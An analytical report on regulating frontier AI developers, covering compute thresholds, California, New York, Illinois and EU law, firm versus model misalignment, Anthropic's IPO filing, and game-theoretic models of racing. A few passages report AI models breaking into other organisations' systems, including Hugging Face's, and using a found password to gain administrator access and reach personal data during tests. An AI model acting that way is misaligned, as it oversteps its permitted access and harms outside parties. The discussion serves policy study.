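# Regulating frontier AI developers whose commercial incentives diverge from public welfare

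## What frontier developers do and who regulates them now

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. Few companies do this work because it costs so much. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a frontier model to need hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power, and concluded that well-targeted rules would burden only a handful of firms. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control.

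Legislators have mostly defined frontier models more crudely, by training compute, because nobody can test a model for danger before it exists. Training compute is the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to make the model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach the American threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take just under four months.

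Compute thresholds let a developer work out in advance whether a law covers it, and outsiders may be able to check. But compute measures effort, and better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Third Way notes that the European Commission can designate such a model as risky case by case. California's Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommendations for updating the definition, the first by January 2027 and then yearly.

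### Three uses for the same chips

Frontier developers use their compute mainly for capability research, safety research and serving customers. To make models more capable, they train larger ones and run many smaller experiments to find which methods are worth scaling up. Safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities and looking for ways to keep them under control. Serving customers takes compute because models use it to produce every answer.

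A developer has a fixed number of chips at any given moment, so capability research, safety research and serving customers compete for them. A hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips might use 60,000 for capability research, 5,000 for safety research and 35,000 to serve customers. Doubling the safety share would mean giving up about 8% of capability research or about 14% of the capacity that earns the company's revenue. These categories also overlap. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and certainly makes it easier to sell. Neither California's statute nor New York's requires developers to disclose how they divide their chips among these uses, so outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

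Some of the harms and benefits of that choice fall on people other than the developer. Economists call these effects externalities. Suppose a developer cuts a month of testing and the model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The developer gains a month of sales, while the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Externalities can also be good. If the developer publishes a better testing method, its rivals' customers are safer too, but the developer earns nothing from that.

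### From a training run to the public

To build a model, a developer first commits chips to a training run. In the first and usually longest phase, the model learns from a very large body of data. Engineers then adjust it through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). The result is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts all of these phases towards its threshold.

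A rule could apply before training starts, as a licence or a cap on the size of the run. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations argues for acting this early because a dangerous model can do harm without anyone deciding to release it. Thieves may copy the weights, or staff may leak them by accident. The Centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees in advance. Its examples come from an older generation of models, but the point about theft does not depend on them. Anderljung and colleagues stress that new abilities appear unpredictably and are often discovered only through intensive testing, so a regulator would have very little evidence for judging those guarantees before training.

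The next stage a law could regulate is testing. Developers, sometimes with outside evaluators, test the finished model for dangerous capabilities and for ways around its safeguards. A law could prescribe the tests, require outsiders to run them, or make the next step depend on the results.

That next step is usually internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model itself, often before any customer has it. Employees may use the model to write code or run experiments before the public knows about it. The debate about unreleased models changed in 2026, when OpenAI models, mainly one kept for internal research, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI described the break-in in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

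Internal deployment is also the setting for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. People worry that the gains will compound. If each generation of models made research 50% faster, and the first successor took twelve months to build, the second would take eight months and the third a little over five. Scarce chips or slow experiments could break that pattern. If they did not, a regulator who heard from a developer every three months would be reading about a model that was already close to obsolete.

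Public release comes next. Anderljung and colleagues describe options ranging from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to holding a model back until the risks have fallen. After release, users connect the model to new tools and developers modify it. If the weights are available, outsiders can also retrain it. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which removing a model's safety training cost as little as $200. Rules for this stage cover monitoring, accident reporting and new assessments when a model changes.

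All of these rules apply to a particular model at a particular moment. A government could instead regulate how quickly one model follows another. Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast AI capabilities advance, by any means, such as a complete pause or a required one-month wait before a developer uses a new model in its own research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for strong regulation to "pace the frontier in democracies", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Amodei tied the idea to export controls on chips and other measures to slow China down, to make pacing feasible for democracies.

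### The law in December 2026

Three American states have enacted statutes on frontier AI, but as of December 2026 only California's, SB 53, is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis of SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles dangers from using its models internally. The company must also send the state's Office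 of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal dangers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law protects safety employees who report a serious danger.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition excludes harm that builds up slowly across millions of users. Most near misses are not reportable either, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report require that someone has already been harmed.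 The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A young company with billions in investment but little revenue could train a model above the threshold without having to publish a framework. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model and notify the state of incidents, but the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

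New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law, and adds a filing requirement and a specialised office to supervise developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the company's main owners and a contact for officials. Developers also share the office's costs. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's act lacks California's protection for employees.

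Illinois requires the same kinds of disclosure and, from 2028, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require such an audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's filing and whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and the duty to have a framework on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees the audit as a shift from transparency to verification.

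In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that preceded final passage, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The audit should catch a company that skips tests it promised to run, but a company could pass by promising very little and doing it.

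*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes do share these features, though New York's filing rule and the Illinois audit go further. Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He has a point, since tests written into law in 2024 would cover the wrong things by now. But all three laws let the developer set its own standard. California's statute requires a company to explain how it decides that a model is safe enough, and leaves the decision to the company. A developer can rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can publish the report on a new model on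 the day of release, and no official has to approve it first.

A developer that breaks a promise in its published framework now breaks the law, which was not the case when frameworks were voluntary. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

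The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American statutes, which mostly require developers to describe what they do, because it also requires some developers to act on risks. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to the businesses that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no "systemic risk". The 10²⁵ threshold mainly determines which models carry that risk. Their providers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

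The reporting duty may be narrower than it looks. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal institute LawAI, points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident is written for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. "Property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that damaged only data might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines on models acknowledge the mismatch and offer a workaround for cybersecurity. Disagreements over definitions are common in this field. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that governments agree on the broad outline but still differ over key terms and scope.

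The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier AI. Several bills are pending, and Newsweek reports that members of both parties are forming a House caucus on AI safety before the new Congress meets in January 2027. For now, states regulate frontier developers. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine think the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

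That standard may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal act could therefore leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock calls one proposal the best federal framework yet but judges it harmful as written because it would override so much state law.

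## How a developer's interest parts from the public's

A law on frontier AI is worthwhile only if developers would otherwise do something that leaves the public worse off. Firm misalignment is a gap between what best serves a developer's own objective and what is best for the public. The loss from firm misalignment is how much lower expected public welfare is under the option the developer would choose than under the option that would do the most good overall, counting everyone the decision affects, including the developer's owners. This loss can be zero even if the developer cares only about profit, because the most profitable option is sometimes also the best one for everyone else.

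Model misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, separate the two problems by asking whose goals the system serves. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, and social alignment if they are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

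In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications. He wants to avoid racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the program infers it from names and addresses and still makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wants. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people using it. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but changes nothing. The system does exactly what Mark wants, and the public is worse off. Better engineering would have helped Ted, but it could increase the harm in Mark's case by making the system better at achieving his aim.

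In real incidents, it is harder to separate a misaligned model from a misaligned firm. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Presumably nobody at the company wanted them to break into real systems, so this looks like a failure to convey the goal, which Korinek and Balwit treat as part of direct alignment. But a company's spending on preventing such accidents depends partly on how much of the damage it expects to pay for, so a firm's misalignment with the public can also lead to misaligned models.

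All of this assumes that someone can say what is best for the public. Korinek and Balwit concede that perfect social alignment is unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ranking, in which society can compare some outcomes but not others. This is often enough for regulators, who don't need an exact theory of welfare to prefer a tested model to an untested one when the possible harm is very large.

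### Releasing now or waiting six months

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it now or test it for another six months. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| | Release now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | 10 | 8 |
| Public benefit, including that profit | 30 | 25 |
| Chance of a harm of 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Most the developer can lose from the harm | 5 | 5 |
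| Developer's expected result | 10 − (0.02 × 5) = 9.9 | 8 − (0.005 × 5) = 7.975 |
| Society's expected result | 30 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 10 | 25 − (0.005 × 1,000) = 20 |

The developer releases the model even though waiting would have been better for society. The firm's misalignment with the public interest costs the public an expected 10 billion dollars, although the model works as intended and the developer judged the odds correctly.

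The developer could choose to wait even if it bore only part of the harm from a disaster. Waiting costs it 2 billion in profit and lowers the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points, so it would wait if it stood to lose more than about 133 billion (2 divided by 0.015). Waiting costs society 5 billion, so society should wait only if the total harm would exceed about 333 billion.

### Where the gap comes from

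Most of the gap in the example comes from harm that falls on others. The developer counts only 5 billion of a possible 1,000 billion in harm because a company cannot pay out more than it has, and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Insurance could help if insurers had to cover the full harm, because they would charge reckless developers more. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

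Developers also care more than the public does about who receives the gains. If a developer releases early and takes 2 billion dollars of profit from a rival, its own profit rises by 2 billion, but the public may gain nothing. The public might also value each dollar of the developer's profit at only fifty cents, because most of it goes to people who are already rich. Releasing now would then be worth 5 billion to society and waiting 16 billion, so the cost of the developer's choice would rise from 10 billion to 11 billion. That increase is small compared with the effect of the uncounted harm. But these calculations leave out political power, and Anthropic itself warns that AI could concentrate power as well as wealth.

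However, other people receive 20 of the 30 billion dollars of benefit from an early release, and the developer cannot charge them for it. On its own, this would make developers release too slowly. If the harm in the same example were 200 billion dollars instead of 1,000 billion, and the developer had to pay for all of it, the developer would expect to gain 6 billion from releasing early and 7 billion from waiting, so it would wait. Society would expect to gain 26 billion from early release and 24 billion from waiting. A rule that made developers pay for every harm but ignored the benefits they give away would therefore delay a useful model in this case.

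A developer that fully shares the public's goals could also release too early because it disagrees about the risk. Suppose it weighs the full benefit and the full harm but thinks the chances of disaster are a tenth as large, 0.2% now and 0.05% after six months. It then expects society to gain 28 billion from release and 24.5 billion from waiting. Making it pay for the harm wouldn't change its decision, because it would expect to keep 8 billion by releasing and 7.5 billion by waiting. If its estimates are right, releasing is the right choice, and a regulator that forced it to wait would make society worse off.

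Whether a developer should release now or wait depends much more on how far waiting would lower the risk than on the overall level of risk. A developer that weighs everyone's interests should release if it thinks six months of testing would cut the chance of disaster by less than half a percentage point. This helps explain how people who think AI might kill everyone can keep building it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reports. Yet Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). If rivals would build the same thing anyway, one company's delay does very little to reduce the risk.

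Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from the company in September 2026, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they can do it more safely than the competition must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is right.

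Outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer holds a belief sincerely or because it is convenient, since the developer would release its model on the same date either way. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This makes simple greed a less likely explanation in their case, but it doesn't entirely remove the incentive, because founders who want to give money away still have reason to want more of it.

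### What Anthropic told its investors

A company usually files a Form S-1, which describes its business, accounts and risks to investors, before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

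Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. The six-month delay in the example is such a test because it costs 2 billion dollars. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what a real delay would cost.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 55 cents of every dollar of its $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Mills puts its future commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic also warns that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on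 others and bring debt repayments forward. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would lose sales and still owe the minimum payments.

These bills probably create less pressure than their totals suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Then, on November 18, the company priced its shares at $83 and offered about 956 million of them itself, worth roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). A company with that much money could survive a six-month delay to one model.

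The share price may be a stronger source of pressure. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion. Investors who pay that much are paying mainly for future growth, and a long delay would give them reason to doubt it. They cannot easily dictate the company's decisions, because the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But they can sell their shares, and a lower price would make it more expensive to raise money for more chips.

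Anthropic acknowledges part of this conflict. Mills reports that the company tells investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic argues it must achieve or lose to its rivals. On that reading, Anthropic thinks that to stay in business it must do the research that most makes people worry about loss of control. The company also tells investors that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models.

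The warnings are weaker evidence than the contracts and accounts, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A long list does not prove that the directors worry about every item. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers might have reasons for that too, since a promise to sacrifice profit would be hard to sell to investors and awkward to break.

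Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats job losses, rogue agents and catastrophe only as risks to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products could harm everyone else. To show what the filing omits, he compares it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability in people who let a machine do their work.

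The comparison is a little unfair, because an S-1 exists to inform investors. Also, some of Chakravorti's cases have nothing to do with Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people before Anthropic had released any product. Still, the omission fits the example, in which the developer's accounts include the 5 billion dollars it could lose but not the other 995 billion.

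### Whether customers and reputation close the gap

One reply is that a developer has far more than $5 billion to lose. A disaster would scare away customers and sink the share price, so self-interest should make it careful. This is a serious argument for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The developer in the example would wait if it expected to lose more than $133 billion, which is only about 9% of Anthropic's value at the offering. A catastrophe could plausibly cost a company more than that.

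But the same valuation makes waiting more expensive. If a six-month delay made investors think the company was falling behind and the shares fell by 1%, the owners would lose 15 billion dollars. Waiting would then pay off only if the developer expected to lose at least 1,000 billion dollars from the disaster. Concern for reputation also works only when people can trace the harm to a particular company. If a criminal used several models to plan an attack, it might be unclear which company was responsible, and slow damage to people's skills would be even harder to trace. In the worst case, human extinction, no customers would be left to switch to a competitor.

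Customers can apply pressure earlier by refusing to buy models they consider unsafe, and they have good reason to do so when they would suffer the harm themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a business that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. More capable AI raises productivity, but businesses often give it more access to their data and systems, so a breach does more damage. Choi finds that when breaches are costly enough, more capable AI can lead a business to use AI less. A hospital or bank in that position should be willing to pay for a model that is easier to control.

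The trouble is that each business counts only its own losses. Call the model's capability *θ*, the business's readiness to use AI *μ*, and the severity of a breach *λ*. When *λθ* is above 1, solving Choi's profit equation for the best breadth of use gives

*θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*).

With *θ* at 4, *μ* at 5 and *λ* at 1, the business uses AI at a breadth of 6. If a breach does three times as much damage to outsiders as to the business, society should set *λ* at 4, and the best breadth is only 2. The business therefore uses AI three times as widely as it should, even though it is careful about its own losses.

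Many customers do not even protect themselves well. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. The survey is indirect evidence, since it measured how organisations managed their agents, not what they looked for when buying a model. Still, customers who give agents unnecessary access are unlikely to scrutinise their suppliers strictly.

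In the clearest case from early 2026, a customer wanted fewer restrictions. The US government sought to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February by announcing a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", Nolan reports. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections.

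This episode is evidence against the idea that Anthropic will do anything for a sale, and it shows that a large customer can punish a developer for keeping a limit. Investors seem to have been more forgiving. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status might lead some of them to discount the stock, particularly if the Pentagon dispute drew attention to that status. But the shares sold above the expected price range in November. Investors may have valued Anthropic's principles or expected them to cost the company little.

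Business customers have been pressing AI developers on price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% of respondents reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Customers also care about quality. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over the third quarter, a slowdown that Mowshowitz attributes partly to models that users disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI. A developer that spends an extra six months on testing will face that kind of pressure long before it gets any credit for preventing an accident.

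Customers most reliably reward direct alignment with themselves, meaning a model that follows their instructions, keeps their data private and doesn't delete their files. Both a bank and a criminal planning to rob it want such a model. Customer demand therefore gives developers a good reason to fix failures like Ted's, but much less reason to fix failures like Mark's.

A reputation for safety can still be valuable, but buyers see very little of what happens inside a developer, so publicity may earn that reputation as effectively as testing does. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. Outsiders can't easily settle the accusation, though Anthropic's costly stand against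 the Pentagon is some evidence that its concern is more than branding. Kreps observes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become much more careful about dangerous questions. She wonders whether the companies will loosen those guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models that are likely to answer whatever a user asks.

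## How competition between developers affects safety

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have good reason to hurry. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange.

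### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are racing to build a very capable AI system. The winner collects a prize of 100 unless a disaster occurs. A disaster costs each firm 100, whoever causes it. The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner has been careful and 20% if it has been fast. Two firms that behave alike are equally likely to win, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time.

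If both firms are careful, each has an even chance of winning a prize that survives 95% of the time. That chance is worth 47.5, and subtracting an expected loss of 5 from disaster leaves 42.5. If only one firm goes fast, it wins without a disaster 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and its careful rival does so 19% of the time. The overall chance of disaster rises to 17%, so the fast firm expects 64 − 17 = 47 and the careful firm expects 19 − 17 = 2. The table gives a firm's expected result for each combination of choices.

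| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 42.5 | 2 |
| Firm is fast | 47 | 20 |

A firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each then expects a payoff of 20, less than half of what it would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is four times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to frontier developers and quoted Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

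If only one firm goes fast, it gains 4.5 and its rival loses 40.5. The rival loses 28.5 from its smaller share of the prize and 12 from the extra disaster risk. The fast firm also bears 12 in extra disaster risk, but accepts it because its chance at the prize is now worth 16.5 more. These figures exclude harm to everyone outside the two firms.

### More firms and more chips

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from the contest for the prize and how much from ignoring harm to others. In Gan's model, each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Slowing down gives safety research more time, and a developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The least it will accept is

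*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. With three developers this comes to 8.3% a month. Impatience contributes 0.25 points, ignoring the other developers' losses 0.5, and the contest 7.5. Developers that all followed one rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

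Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the assumed speed. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest, but only 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. In that case, a policy that shrinks the prize would do less good relative to one that makes developers take the harm into account.

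Adding developers usually makes AI development less safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

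Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms still race to achieve it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that this happens because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

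This critical number also determines whether giving each firm more chips helps. More resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because developers can put resources into safety as well as capability. Above the critical number, more resources raise the risk. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry of two or three firms and reduce it in a crowded one, so a regulator would need to know roughly which kind of industry it was regulating.

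Gan reaches a similar result about the number of developers, calculating a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. That calculation assumes that an extra developer adds danger only by making the others hurry. If every developer brings its own danger, each may race less hard as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

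### Whether a worse disaster would deter them

In the two-firm example, the threat of a worse disaster can keep careful firms careful, but it doesn't necessarily make racing firms slow down. Suppose a disaster costs each firm 300 instead of 100. If both are careful, each expects 32.5, and a firm that went fast alone would expect only 13, so neither has a reason to speed up. But if both are already going fast, each expects to lose 20, and a firm that slowed down alone would expect to lose 32. Neither then has a reason to slow down alone, even though both would do better if both slowed down.

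If a disaster would cost each firm more than 137.5, two firms that are already careful will stay careful. The cost has to exceed 700 before one firm will slow down while the other keeps racing. Between those figures, each firm is willing to be careful but needs confidence that the other will be too.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. For example, a rival may be about to release a system with a 20% chance of ruining everyone, and a firm may be able to release first only with an equally dangerous system. The firm faces the 20% risk either way, but it has an 80% chance of the prize if it goes first and no chance if it waits. If the prize is worth 100, going first is better by 80, whether the firm would lose 100 or a million in the disaster. Tan uses the term "suicide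 region" for the conditions under which firms rationally release a system with negative expected value. He finds that this region widens as the disaster gets worse, because the firms' decision stays the same while the expected value of release falls below zero in more cases.

The argument holds only if a firm cannot lower the total risk by holding back and second place is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. They consider players deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan assumes the race is under way and the opponent will speed up by default.

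Second place is worth something today. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic official Ryan Baasch describes developers overtaking each other on some benchmark every week. A firm that expects another chance to lead in a few months has less reason to risk everything to lead now. Recursive self-improvement could change that, because a developer whose models speed up its own research might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Tan's model therefore describes a possible final stage of the race better than it describes the market in 2026.

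For more ordinary dangers, competition can also make firms too slow to release products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either release a product now or test it first, and compare the outcome with what would maximise the firms' joint profit. When testing is informative and early release wins many customers, competition makes the firms release too soon. The risk of this is greater when their products are similar, because a firm whose product is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and so to be a serious competitor. But when testing reveals little, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from the result, so too few release early. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which is much more realistic for a faulty medical chatbot than for a loss of control over an AI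 system.

### Finding out whether a rival has slowed down

A firm that would slow down if its rival did needs to know what its rival is doing. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. Each advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, though using existing technology is safe. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

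If a firm stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the firm falls behind while still in danger from the rival's research. With a long enough delay, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. How long the delay must be depends on the payoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm's payoff is 10 if both stop at once, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. Stopping together is so much better that the average delay would have to be 15 times the expected wait for a disaster before endless racing could persist.

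Distrust makes it harder for firms to stop racing. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. With an average monitoring delay of three time units, both firms could still stop immediately. If the delay is cut to one unit, they won't, because each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the delay is cut to half a unit, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and wait for the rival to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, though only in this intermediate range of trust.

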